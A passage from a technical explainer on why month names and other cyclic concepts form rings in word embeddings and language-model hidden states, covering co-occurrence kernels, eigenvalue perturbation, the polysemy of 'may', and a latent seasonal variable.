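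Since the coordinates scale with the square root of the eigenvalue, the main ring is an ellipse, about 17% longer in one direction than in the other. For the half-yearly ring, the difference is about 8%. The angles fit better on the main ring, where the median step from one month to the next is 31°, against a predicted 30°. On the half-yearly ring, the median step is 66°, against a predicted 60°.

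For an overall score, Storan and colleagues predicted each month's position in these four dimensions from the averaged kernel. They rotated or reflected the prediction within each plane to fit the data best, and took the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the actual embedding. The mean over the months was 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16°. With shuffled month labels the mean was 0.35, and 95% of 500 shuffles stayed below 0.53. (Shuffled labels score above zero because the best rotation always fits some of the disorder.)

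The kernel and the embeddings in this test come from the same table, so the test shows that the months' embeddings match those a symmetric version of the table would give. It doesn't show whether the kernel of one text predicts the embeddings of another.

### Counting by passage instead of by window

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, counted differently. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each block becomes a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, which ignores how often a word occurs in the block and how near it is to other words.

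They then computed the correlations between the twelve months. If two words each occur in a share p of the blocks, and occur together R times as often as chance predicts, their correlation is

p(R − 1) / (1 − p)

For equally common months, the correlation therefore depends only on the ratio of their co-occurrence to chance, as M* does. The diagonal is consistent with the symmetry because every word has correlation 1 with itself.

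The table of correlations is again cyclic. January, for example, correlates more strongly with February and December than with August. The months form a circle when plotted on the first two principal components. The symmetry also appears when the unit is a passage of many sentences, so it is not an artefact of the 16-word window.

Prieto and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. Theirs represents each word as a vector of 1,000 numbers and compresses a block into the sum of its words' vectors. To restore a word's entry, it takes the inner product of that sum with the word's vector, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero (a step called a ReLU).

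With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the vectors must overlap, so the presence of one word leaks into the reconstruction of others. This leakage can help if the words tend to occur together, though earlier work on such networks treated it mainly as noise for the ReLU to remove. For example, a block of text that mentions December often mentions Christmas too, so the overlap between their vectors improves the reconstruction of "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, as expected for vectors spaced around a circle.

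The months' vectors in the trained autoencoder form a circle in calendar order. A decoder without the ReLU still recovers the month entries with R² = 0.98, so the ReLU contributes little to reconstructing them.

In autoencoders, however, the circle depends on compression. With more dimensions, the months' vectors become closer to perpendicular and the circle disappears, though the first ten Roman numerals still form an ordered pattern at the same size. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, so with enough dimensions it can give each month its own direction. Embeddings that factorize M* have to reproduce the co-occurrences, so they keep the circle however many dimensions they have.

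The three measurements for months support one another across very different text sizes and two ways of counting. But all three texts come from English Wikipedia, so they are weaker evidence about novels, newspapers or other languages, where writers may mention the seasons in different ways.

### Weekdays and hours

None of these three papers shows how the co-occurrence of weekdays varies with the number of days between them. The nearest evidence is from Prieto and colleagues, who plotted the WikiText-103 vectors for weekdays and months in three dimensions. They describe both as having structure beyond a flat circle, but find it clear only for the months, whose third component rises and falls around the ring.

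They also repeated their main experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found a ring in both the data and the trained weights. This would be the only result from outside Wikipedia, but it is unclear which words it concerns, because the figure caption refers to days of the week and the text refers to months.

A ring of weekdays in the right order is weaker evidence than a ring of months, because seven points can be ordered around a circle in only 360 ways (counting rotations and reflections as the same), while twelve can be ordered in about 20 million. A direct test would compare the 28 distinct entries of the weekday table with the four values of a kernel. Weekdays may fit less closely than months, because the weekend sets two neighbouring days apart from the other five. The weekday rings that Engels and colleagues found in language models are consistent with the symmetry,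 but these papers don't measure how closely weekdays in real text fit the symmetry.

The three papers give no counts for clock hours either, and hours would be hard to count in their texts. Karkada and colleagues replaced punctuation with spaces, which turns "3:00" into "3" and "00". Text8 spells out every digit, which gives "three zero zero". In both cases the hour looks the same as every other three in the encyclopedia, so a count would first have to separate times of day from other numbers.

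Translation symmetry has therefore been measured for month names, but it is an assumption for weekdays, hours and the colour wheel. Karkada and colleagues mention the colour wheel as another cyclic concept but give no counts for it.

### The months in Gemma 2 2B

A large language model doesn't factorize a table of counts, so the kernel makes no strict prediction about its hidden states. Karkada and colleagues compared the two anyway, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that Google released in 2024. It has 26 layers, and each hidden state has 2,304 numbers. They gave the model the sentence "The month of the year is x" for each month x and took the hidden state at the end of the sentence.

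In the shape predicted by the exponential kernel, the Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma's hidden states, the leading principal components place the months on a closed loop in calendar order. The three centred Gram matrices also look alike, which is a stronger match than the loop alone.

The comparison with Gemma is only visual, without a score like the 0.96 for text8. The decay rate in the prediction comes from Wikipedia, whereas Gemma learned from a far larger mixture of text whose co-occurrences were not counted. The theory also has no counterpart to layers. When Gemma is given the full sentence, the ring becomes rounder from layer to layer as the model disambiguates "May" as a month. The symmetry in Wikipedia predicts the kind of shape in Gemma, but not its size or how it changes across layers.

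### Why counts might matter in deeper layers

Beyond the first layer, a word's hidden state depends on the text before it, so it isn't obvious why it should still reflect co-occurrence counts. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*.

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which move information between words. For each word, a head assigns weights to that word and the ones before it. These weights add up to one and differ from one sentence to the next. The head then computes a vector from each of these words' hidden states and adds the weighted average of the vectors to the current word's hidden state.

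Adler and colleagues averaged the attention weights over up to two million tokens of web text, where a token is a word or part of a word. This gave a fixed table for each head, which they call the attention mean field, showing the average weight that one token gives to another. They found that it correlates strongly with co-occurrence. So on average, the information a head mixes into a word's hidden state comes mostly from words that tend to appear near it.

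To test how much the averages explain, they tried to predict the average hidden state of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in every layer. They started from the input embeddings and used the fixed tables in place of the real attention. They then repeated the calculation with simpler substitutes, including a table of co-occurrences within five words. The scores below are cosines between the predicted and actual averages, after centring:

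| Substitute for attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| The same weights for every token | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| No surrounding words | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

(The low score for co-occurrence in Qwen, a larger Chinese model, comes from a numerical instability in the first layer, so it is little guide to the value of the counts.)

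In GPT-2 and Gemma, co-occurrence does better than the other two substitutes. But most of the score remains without any surrounding words, because the input embeddings and the rest of the network already determine much of the average. Measured attention adds 0.11 to this baseline in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Gemma. Co-occurrence gives about a third of that gain in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma.

If the average attention between two months depended only on the distance between them, an attention head's table of these averages would be circulant. Averaging vectors with such a table multiplies each Fourier mode by a number, so a ring in one layer would remain a ring in the next, apart from the effects of other words and of the layer's nonlinear steps. This is a conjecture. Adler and colleagues scored their predictions over all 1,000 tokens together and did not test whether attention between months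 has this symmetry.

The case for simple statistics is strongest early in training. Adler and colleagues studied three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at 19 points in training. For the most frequent tokens, they replaced each attention head's output with an estimate based on the head's average behaviour and on which tokens were present, ignoring their order. Up to about step 100, or some 200 million training tokens, the models' predictions stayed essentially as accurate, although the models had already learned a good deal. Tokens then draw attention roughly in proportion to how often they occur in the context, so the heads pass on little more than which words appear together.

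From about step 128, the heads become selective and the replacement begins to make the predictions worse. The damage grows for the rest of training as the models come to rely on word order and the particular passage. Adler and colleagues therefore argue that co-occurrence alone cannot fully explain the geometry of a trained model.

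## How noise, double meanings and special dates distort the ring

To see how a real table departs from the ideal one, split it into two parts:

M* = C + E

C is the circulant table whose entry at each separation is the average of the measured entries at that separation. E is the measured table minus C, so its entries average to zero at every separation. The Fourier modes are eigenvectors of C, but E disturbs them by stretching the circle into an ellipse within a Fourier plane and by mixing waves of different frequencies between planes.

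### From a circle to an ellipse

In C, the sine and cosine of frequency k share the eigenvalue λₖ, so no direction in their plane differs from any other. Even a tiny error breaks this tie. As long as E is small compared with the distance to the other eigenvalues, only its effect inside the plane matters, and there it acts as a 2 × 2 table. Multiplying E on both sides by the scaled cosine list, and using 2 cos x cos y = cos(x − y) + cos(x + y), gives the first entry:

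(1/n) Σ Eᵢⱼ [ cos(2πk(i − j)/n) + cos(2πk(i + j)/n) ], summed over all i and j

The entry for the sine list is the same with a minus sign before the second cosine. The term with i − j would shift both eigenvalues equally, but here it vanishes because E averages to zero at every separation. Two numbers remain:

a = (1/n) Σ Eᵢⱼ cos(2πk(i + j)/n)

b = (1/n) Σ Eᵢⱼ sin(2πk(i + j)/n)

The 2 × 2 table has a and −a on its diagonal and b in the other two places, so its eigenvalues are plus and minus √(a² + b²). The shared eigenvalue therefore splits into

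λₖ + √(a² + b²) and λₖ − √(a² + b²)

The months now lie on an ellipse whose axis lengths are proportional to the square roots of these two eigenvalues. The numbers a and b also determine the ellipse's orientation, so the phase of the two principal components is no longer arbitrary.

An error that depends only on the separation between two months cannot cause the splitting, because the splitting depends on the sum of their positions, i + j. Moving both months one step forward leaves such an error unchanged but raises i + j by two, so as both months move around the year, the cosines run through whole cycles and add up to zero. An error in the kernel can therefore change a circle's size but leaves it round.

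An error that makes all of a month's entries too high by the same amount is also harmless. If Eᵢⱼ = uᵢ + uⱼ, with one number uᵢ for each month i, then multiplying E on both sides by lists that sum to zero gives zero. Centring therefore removes the error completely, however large it is.

For an error that does matter, suppose only the diagonal is wrong, and month i is off by ε cos(2πqi/n), a ripple with q cycles a year. On the diagonal i + j is 2i, so a becomes

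(ε/n) Σ cos(2πqi/n) cos(4πki/n)

Two such waves cancel unless their frequencies match, which requires q = 2k (mod n, counting q and n − q as the same wave). The eigenvalues are then λₖ ± ε/2, or λₖ ± ε if q = n/2. For the main ring of months, only a half-yearly ripple splits the eigenvalues, because the squared cosine is largest in January and July and the squared sine in April and October. An error that raises January and lowers July by the same amount has no net effect on either eigenvalue. One that raises both months and lowers April and October raises the cosine's eigenvalue and lowers the sine's.

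The same rule holds in optics. Light in a microscopic ring can travel clockwise or anticlockwise at the same frequency. *A universal frequency engineering tool for microcavity nonlinear optics* (2020) shows that a ripple in the ring's width splits the shared frequency of a light wave with m cycles around the ring only if the ripple has 2m cycles. Engineers can therefore give the ring several ripples at once to split the frequencies of several chosen waves by different amounts.

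The main ring in the text8 table of Storan and colleagues is 17% longer along one axis than the other because its eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59. Half their difference is √(a² + b²) = 0.29. If a half-yearly ripple on the diagonal were the only cause of the stretching, ε would have to be 0.58.

By a rough estimate, independent noise is unlikely to split the two eigenvalues by 0.58. The squared eigenvalues of the centred table add up to the sum of its squared entries. The four largest contribute 8.6, and the other seven probably add no more than 4. The kernel leaves 13% of the variation unexplained, which implies an error of about 0.1 per entry. If these errors were independent, a and b would also be about 0.1 each, and the two eigenvalues would typically differ by 0.25. A difference of 0.58 would arise in at most a few cases out of a hundred, so either the months in text8 depart systematically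 from the kernel, or the noise in neighbouring entries is correlated.

### Mixing between frequencies

E also couples each wave to waves of other frequencies. To first order, the amount of a wave w that enters another wave v is

Σ w(i) Eᵢⱼ v(j) / (λᵥ − λ_w), summed over all i and j

The numerator is the strength of the coupling, and the denominator is the eigenvalue gap. The effect of the gap is easy to see in the worked example with eigenvalues 2.61, 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 for k = 1 to 5. Suppose the diagonal has a yearly ripple of ε = 0.2. This ripple couples each frequency to the next with strength ε/2 = 0.1. Taking two frequencies at a time, the angle through which their eigenvectors rotate into each other is half the arctangent of 0.2 divided by the gap:

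| Frequencies | Gap | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.71 | 3° |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 13° |
| 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 23° |
| 4 and 5 | 0.11 | 30° |

At 45° the two waves would mix in equal parts. The same error barely changes the main ring but nearly scrambles the fourth and fifth.

Noise distorts the high harmonics first because their eigenvalues lie close together. With an exponential kernel, the eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k² at high frequency, so the gaps between them fall as 1/k³. Doubling the frequency makes the gap about eight times smaller, while random errors are about equally strong at every frequency.

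For larger errors the first-order formula fails, but a theorem that Davis and Kahan proved in 1970 still limits the rotation. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that suits a Fourier plane:

√(sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂) ≤ 2√2 ‖E‖ / gap

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two angles between the true plane and the measured one, and ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which multiplying by E can lengthen a list. The gap is the distance from λₖ to the nearest eigenvalue of another frequency. The original theorem is awkward to apply because it measures the gap between true eigenvalues and measured ones. The version by Yu and colleagues uses only the true eigenvalues, but its bound has an extra factor of two. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes the gap as the strength of the signal and ‖E‖ as the size of the noise.

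The theorem applies to the plane as a whole, so it doesn't matter that the sine and cosine have the same eigenvalue. For the cosine alone, the gap would be zero and the theorem would give no guarantee. We shouldn't expect one, because the phase of a single eigenvector is arbitrary.

No tighter bound holds in general. Yu and colleagues give an example with true eigenvalues of 3 and 1. An error just over half the gap between them can lower the first to slightly below 2 and raise the second to 2, which makes the new leading eigenvector perpendicular to the old one.

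Most errors do far less damage than that. For text8, the purities of the first two components, 0.99 and 0.86, give the actual rotation of the main plane. The squared sines sum to 2 − 0.99 − 0.86 = 0.15, so the left-hand side is 0.39. Random errors of 0.1 in a table of this size have a norm of about 0.6, and the gap between the averages of the first two pairs is 1.06, so the bound is about 1.6. The left-hand side cannot exceed √2, so the theorem guarantees nothing here, even though the plane is largely intact.

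The bound is loose because it allows for the most harmful alignment between the error and the eigenvectors. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) proves a stronger bound that holds with a smaller gap when the error is uncorrelated with the table. Counting noise should mostly be uncorrelated with the table, but the error caused by a word with two meanings is not.

The first-order formula does explain why the two components differ in purity. The component with eigenvalue 2.17 has a gap of 1.29 to the third component, and only 1% of it lies outside the yearly plane. The component with eigenvalue 1.59 has a gap of only 0.71, and 14% of it lies outside the plane. In a table of the whole vocabulary, where many other words also follow the seasons, the gaps can be much larger, and the ring can survive even if every month pair is deleted.

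### Counting noise

How large is the noise in a small text? If a pair of words occurs N times, chance changes the count by about √N, or by a fraction 1/√N. Storan and colleagues write M* as 2 tanh(½ ln R), where R is the ratio of co-occurrence to chance. Differentiating this gives

error in M* ≈ (1 − M*²/4) / √N

A pair of months in text8 that co-occurs at chance level has N of about 17, so its error is about 0.24. A pair that co-occurs four times as often has N = 68, M* = 1.2 and an error of 0.08. In a text 160 times larger, like the Wikipedia sample of Karkada and colleagues, these errors would be about thirteen times smaller.

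Mentions are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. One article that lists events by date can supply dozens of month pairs that all reflect the habits of a few writers. Storan and colleagues therefore estimated the noise with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new texts by resampling the old one. They cut text8 into 40 consecutive segments of about 425,000 words each and resampled whole segments to keep the clusters of mentions together. For each of 300 draws, they picked 40 segments at random with replacement and recomputed the table and its eigenvalues. They then took the range containing the middle 95% of the values for each eigenvalue.

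The bootstrap is less useful for showing whether the ring is really an ellipse. If a program sorts eigenvalues by size, the first will be larger than the second in every draw, even if the true values are equal. The direction of the long axis would be a better test, because it should point to the same months in most draws if the ellipse reflects a real pattern and vary from draw to draw if it is noise.

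This noise shrinks as the text grows. Storan and colleagues use it to explain the ragged sphere that star names form in a few astronomy books. More text doesn't reduce the other distortions, because they come from how people use the words.

### May the month and may the verb

The best-documented distortion in the ring of months comes from "may". The word appears 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as the name of any other month, because most of its uses are as a verb. Both text8 and the Wikipedia sample are entirely in lower case, so the month and the verb look identical.

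Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence of "May" if the word before it was a digit, if the next two words were both digits, or if the word on either side was another month. This left 3,129 occurrences (16.4%), in line with the other months. The mean cosine between predicted and actual embeddings rose from 0.90 to 0.96. The gain totals 0.72 over the twelve months, about what one would expect if May had been badly out of place and the others nearly right.

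The filter is crude. Text8 spells out digits, so the filter counts "the two may differ" as a date. It also misses real dates such as "in may the army advanced." One of its three conditions is that another month stands next to the word, which exaggerates how often May co-occurs with other months. "March" and "august" also have other meanings, but neither occurs more than 3,650 times in text8, so those meanings can't add much.

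The damage that the verb does can be worked out. Let p be the share of occurrences that mean the month, and suppose that the verb appears near month names exactly as often as chance predicts. If May the month co-occurs with another month at R times the chance rate, the word "may" does so at

1 + p(R − 1)

times the chance rate. With p = 0.164, a ratio of 4 for a near month and 2 for a distant one become:

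| | Near month | Distant month | Difference in M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| May as a month only: ratio | 4 | 2 | |
| May as a month only: M* | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| All uses of "may": ratio | 1.49 | 1.16 | |
| All uses of "may": M* | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The difference between near and distant months is less than half what it was, so May moves inwards in the plane of the ring to a little under half the radius. There, a small error is enough to turn it towards the wrong neighbours.

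May also moves away from all the other months. Its average entry in the example falls from 0.93 to 0.27, so if its similarity to itself stays the same, its squared distance from a typical month grows by about 1.3. One of the leading principal components might then mostly separate May from the other eleven months and have little to do with the calendar. Karkada and colleagues therefore left May out when they computed the principal components of their Wikipedia embeddings.

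The verb distorts the ring because it appears near months at a rate unrelated to the season. It would do less harm if it never appeared near a month. The ratios would then be 4p and 2p, so every PMI between May and another month would drop by the same amount, log(1/p). This error has the form uᵢ + uⱼ, which centring removes. M* follows PMI only approximately at such low ratios, so a little distortion would remain.

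A word embedding has a single vector for both meanings of "May", but a language model can adjust the vector to the context. Karkada and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B. When they gave the model only the name of a month, May was out of place on the ring through all the layers. With the full sentence about the month of the year, the distortion faded. The earlier words rule out the verb, and attention brings that information to the last word. The theory of co-occurrence counts explains why May starts out in the wrong place but not how the model corrects this, which Karkada and colleagues name as an open problem.

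### War years and famous dates

Years don't wrap around, so their embeddings form an open curve instead of a ring. The same symmetry would make co-occurrence depend only on how far apart two years are, but some years break it. In the Wikipedia embeddings of Karkada and colleagues, the curve for the years 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the First and Second World Wars, which they attribute to the large number of articles about the wars.

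Wikipedia does mention those years unusually often. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017) collected the dates in articles on the history of nation states in 30 language editions. Mentions peak in the 1910s and 1940s, with another peak for the Napoleonic Wars. Between 60% and 80% of the dates fall after 1800.

Frequent mentions alone cannot bend the curve, because M* divides by how common each word is. The curve's shape depends on which years appear together. An article about the Second World War is likely to mention 1939, 1941 and 1945 within a few lines. If these years appear together more often than other years equally far apart, even after allowing for how common they are, the war years have their own kernel.

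An error confined to a few neighbouring years mixes each wave with many others. The added waves reinforce one another near those years and largely cancel elsewhere, so the wars show up as local kinks and don't change the overall shape of the curve.

Dates within the year vary even more in how often people mention them. Randall Munroe's xkcd comic *Calendar of Meaningful Dates* sizes each date by how often English-language books since 2000 refer to it. According to Popular Science's *Which Dates Matter Most To Us?* (2012), September 11 is the largest, January 1 and July 4 come close, and February 29 is tiny. The first of every month also stands out.

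The frequency itself cancels here too. September 11, like May, should be out of place because it has a second meaning. Most of its mentions presumably refer to the attacks of 2001 and appear near words such as "terrorist", not near September 10 or 12. The dilution formula then applies, with p as the share of mentions that refer to the calendar date. February 29 is so rare that counting noise could move it far from its place.

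The rule about ripples also applies to the firsts of the month, which form a pattern with roughly twelve cycles a year (months differ in length). If this pattern affects the diagonal of the table for the 365 dates, it splits the frequency k = 6 and leaves the yearly circle round. It also couples the yearly wave to the waves with 11 and 13 cycles, but they mix little because the eigenvalues of those two waves are much smaller. The curves that Karkada and colleagues plotted for the dates use only low frequencies, where a monthly pattern would hardly show.

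### The weekend

The evidence that the weekend breaks the symmetry of the week is only indirect. Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015), in *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, found that Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are named less often than the other days on web pages, in American books from 1958 to 2008, and in the British National Corpus. Sixty students also gave fewer associations for these three days. In an online survey during an ordinary week, 38% of 502 people said that the current day felt like a different one. The share was 66% on Tuesday but only 20% on Sunday, and three quarters of the mix-ups were with the day before or after. When Monday was a public holiday, it tended to feel like Sunday.

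None of this measures how often the names of two days occur together, and M* removes the differences in frequency. The survey does suggest that people group days into workdays and weekend as well as putting them in order, and writers may do the same.

Suppose weekdays co-occur more with each other, as do Saturday and Sunday, so that the table has an extra amount g wherever two days belong to the same group. After centring, about 65% of this effect, measured by variance, falls in the plane of the main ring, along the line from the point midway between Saturday and Sunday to Wednesday. The two main eigenvalues both start at λ₁, but one rises by 1.86g and the other stays the same. If λ₁ is 1 and g is 0.1, the ring becomes 9% longer in that direction.

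The weekend would thus stretch the ring but keep the days in order, and the stretch would be hard to see from a plot alone. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured angles of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 51° in an even ring. An ellipse with an axis ratio of about 1.2 could produce this much unevenness, but so could other distortions.

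### Split numbers and uneven spacing

Some distortions come from how a model tokenizes its input. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 all end in the same two tokens. Karkada and colleagues found that the model's hidden states for such years resemble each other, and the Gram matrix has bright off-diagonal lines at separations where the last digit or the last two digits agree.

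The extra similarity between years that share digits comes from decimal notation rather than history, but it doesn't break the symmetry. Two years share their last digit exactly when they differ by a multiple of ten, so the extra similarity depends only on their separation. It adds peaks to the kernel every ten and every hundred years, which strengthen waves with those periods.

The names of US states cause a different problem in the same model, because the strongest component of their hidden states separates two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Whether a name has two tokens doesn't depend on the distance between states, so no kernel based on distance can account for this effect. Karkada and colleagues left that component out of their plots, which works because the effect is concentrated in a single direction.

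The derivation also assumes that the concepts are evenly spaced, which is nearly true of the months. They have between 28 and 31 days, but the middle of each month lies within two days of its evenly spaced position, or less than 2° on the circle. States on a map are spaced much less evenly, so their eigenvectors have no simple formula. Karkada and colleagues computed them numerically and found that the leading ones still vary slowly from place to place, like the waves on an even grid.

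When points are unevenly spaced, unequal eigenvalues don't necessarily mean that the points lie on an ellipse. Removing May from twelve evenly spaced points on a circle reduces the sum of squared coordinates in May's direction from 6 to 4.9, but leaves the sum in the perpendicular direction at 6. The square roots of these sums have a ratio of 1.1, although the remaining eleven points still lie on the circle. All twelve months are present in text8, so a missing month can't explain why its two main eigenvalues differ.

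## A shared seasonal variable and why the ring survives deleted data

Karkada and colleagues found that the ring survives erasing the month block of M*, even though the ring should come from that block. They set the co-occurrence probability of every pair of months, including each month with itself, to what chance predicts. This makes all 144 entries of the block zero and leaves the rest of the 25,000-word table unchanged. When they factorized the edited table into 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in calendar order. (They again left May out of the principal components.) The inner products between the months' embeddings were also close to the erased entries.

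The months' positions must therefore come from the other 24,988 words. After the edit, the rows for January and July still have entries for "ski" and "beach". Months with similar rows get similar embeddings, whether or not they appear together.

### A season behind the words

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a latent variable, a quantity that influences which words appear but that nobody records in the counts. Here it is the time of year t that a passage is about. Each seasonal word i has a centre tᵢ, the time of year when it is most common, and its probability in a passage about time t is

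P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The seasonal profile g is symmetric, peaks at zero and falls towards the opposite season. It averages zero over the year, so P(i) remains the word's overall probability. If g(0) is 0.5, a word is 50% more common at its peak than on average. All words share the same profile and differ only in their centres.

The model also assumes that once the season is fixed, words occur independently of one another. The co-occurrence probability of two words is then the average, over the year, of the product of their probabilities:

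P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × average of (1 + g(t − tᵢ)) (1 + g(t − tⱼ))

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, two terms with a single g, and the product of both. The single terms average to zero, which leaves

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

K is the autocorrelation of g, which is the average over the year of g times a copy of itself shifted by the distance between the two centres. Moving both centres by the same amount doesn't change K, so the ratio of co-occurrence to chance depends only on how far apart the two words are in the year. The derivation of the ring assumed this translation symmetry, but here it follows from the model.

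The model assumes that words share a common profile. If some words had narrow profiles and others broad ones, the ratio would depend on the words themselves as well as the distance between them. A common profile is plausible for month names but less so for "christmas" and "cold". The model also doesn't predict the exponential kernel that fits the months in Wikipedia, since different profiles give different kernels.

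The months themselves may not be independent within a season either. A history of a military campaign may mention January and then February because it tells events in order, rather than because both words suit a passage about winter. Such texts could produce the same symmetry without a shared seasonal variable. But the deletion experiment removes the direct co-occurrences between months, so the ring that remains can't depend on them.

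### A purely yearly rhythm

The simplest profile is a single wave, g(t) = a cos(2πt/T), where T is the length of the year and a is at most 1, because a probability can't be negative. Its autocorrelation is another wave:

K(Δ) = (a²/2) cos(2πΔ/T)

If the table contained K itself and the N words had evenly spread centres, the table would have just two nonzero eigenvalues, both equal to Na²/4, and the embedding would be one flat circle.

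But PMI is the logarithm of 1 + K, which is roughly K − K²/2. Squaring a cosine produces a wave of twice the frequency, so

PMI ≈ −a⁴/16 + (a²/2) cos(2πΔ/T) − (a⁴/16) cos(4πΔ/T)

M* has the same three terms, since it differs from PMI only at third order and higher in K. The constant drops out when we centre the embeddings. The last term is a half-yearly wave with a negative coefficient. Its eigenvalue is −Na⁴/32, which is −a²/8 times the main eigenvalue.

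With one vector per word, the embedding loses this wave and the ring stays flat. With separate centre and neighbour vectors, the months gain a second circle whose radius is a/√8 times that of the first, or about 35% for the strongest possible rhythm. This bends the ring into a saddle. The bend comes entirely from the logarithm, since nothing in the text has a half-yearly rhythm.

For real months in text8, the small Wikipedia sample, the two half-yearly eigenvalues are positive and average 44% of the yearly ones, so the profile must be more sharply peaked than a cosine. A half-yearly wave of size b in the profile adds b²/2 to the half-yearly coefficient, which outweighs the negative term once b exceeds about 0.35a². A single wave also can't make two words co-occur at more than 1.5 times the chance rate, whereas two words that appeared only in the same single month of the year would co-occur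 at 12 times the chance rate.

### Why 144 entries hardly matter

Each eigenvalue of the seasonal table is a sum over all N seasonal words, so the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N. Deleting the month pairs changes 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is. Karkada and colleagues conclude from the Davis–Kahan theorem that the deletion's effect on the leading eigenvectors, and therefore on the embeddings, shrinks to zero as N grows.

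That argument leaves a gap, because the months are only twelve entries in a very long eigenvector, which could change completely at those entries while barely changing as a whole. We can check whether this happens in the cosine case, where, ignoring the half-yearly term, each entry of the table is 0.2 times the cosine of the angle between two words. If we add H other seasonal words, spread evenly over the year, to the twelve months, both yearly eigenvalues are 0.1(H + 12).

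After the deletion, take a cosine list over the months and another over the other words, each scaled to length one. The table acts on these two lists as the 2 × 2 table

| | Months | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 0 | 0.1√(12H) |
| Other words | 0.1√(12H) | 0.1H |

where the zero is the deleted block. The eigenvalues are 0.05(H ± √(H² + 48H)), one positive and one negative. The sine lists give the same pair. If the embedding keeps only the positive eigenvalues, the months form a ring with these radii:

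| Other seasonal words | Eigenvalue before | Positive eigenvalue after | Negative eigenvalue after | Radius compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.70 | −0.70 | 64% |
| 100 | 11.2 | 11.08 | −1.08 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 101.2 | 101.19 | −1.19 | 99% |

So the months do keep their places, and with 1,000 other words the ring is almost its old size.

The table also explains how an embedding can restore entries that somebody has set to zero. In the month block, the contributions of the positive and negative eigenvalues cancel exactly, which is what makes the entries zero. An embedding with few dimensions keeps the eigenvalue of 101.19 and drops the one of −1.19. Without the negative part there is nothing to cancel the ring. This is why the robustness belongs to embeddings of moderate size: with enough dimensions, the products of centre and neighbour vectors would reproduce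 the zeros. (Even then the centre vectors would form a ring, since they keep the negative part at its absolute value.)

The proof holds in the limit of many seasonal words and a fixed number of dimensions. It doesn't establish how many of Wikipedia's 25,000 most common words are seasonal enough to count, or whether 1,000 dimensions are few enough for the limit to be a good approximation.

Seasonal words probably crowd around Christmas and high summer, so evenly spread centres are another idealization. Suppose that most of 100 such words lie near January or July, so that 90% of their summed squared coordinates fall along that axis. By the same calculation, the recovered ring would keep 94% of its radius towards January and July, but only 74% towards April and October. The months would stay in order, and a larger vocabulary would make the ring rounder.

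### Ten helper words

If the other words restore the ring, a few well-chosen ones might be enough. Karkada and colleagues cut the table down to the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again set all the month pairs to zero, and factorized it. The months came out in the right order, this time including May.

To find seasonal words, they measured the affinity of every word in the vocabulary with each of the twelve month embeddings. They multiplied each word's affinity for month m by exp(2πim/12) and added the twelve results. A word with the same affinity for every month gets a total of zero, because the twelve directions cancel. For a seasonal word, the total is a complex number whose angle gives the time of year and whose size measures how seasonal the word is. The 100 words with the largest totals reconstructed the ring very well.

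With the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The entries for these words show no seasonal pattern across the months. There are more number words than the ten seasonal words, so the number of words alone can't explain why the seasonal words succeeded.

A few helper words are enough to recover the ring. The months' entries for "ski" form a wave, high in winter and low in summer, so April and October look alike. Adding "beach" helps little because its wave is nearly the same one upside down. A third word that peaks in spring or autumn separates the two months. In a table without noise, two helpers would be enough, as long as their peaks were neither at the same time of year nor half a year apart.

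Real entries are noisy, and using more helpers averages the noise out. Karkada and colleagues measured the error as the misfit left after matching the reconstructed months to the originals as closely as possible. With helpers from the top 100, the error fell as 1/√H, where H is the number of helpers. This is the usual rate for averaging independent errors, so halving the error takes four times as many helpers.

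The test is somewhat circular because it selects the helper words using the month embeddings, which already contain the calendar. It shows that a few seasonal words carry enough information to order the months, but not that those words could be picked without knowing the order. Randomly chosen words avoid this problem, and their errors also fell as more words were added, though the errors were larger and fell more slowly. The seasonal signal therefore seems to extend well beyond the most obvious words.

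### Seasons alongside other meanings

Real words differ in more than season. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, and "king" and "kings" differ in number. Karkada and colleagues therefore extended the model by giving each word one of N seasons and d binary attributes, each +1 or −1. The vocabulary has one word for every combination, or N × 2ᵈ words.

Season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, so their effects multiply. Two words that agree on attribute r co-occur 1 + sᵣ times as often as they otherwise would, and two that disagree 1 − sᵣ times as often. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

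PMI = (seasonal part) + constant + Σ βᵣaᵣbᵣ, summed over the attributes r

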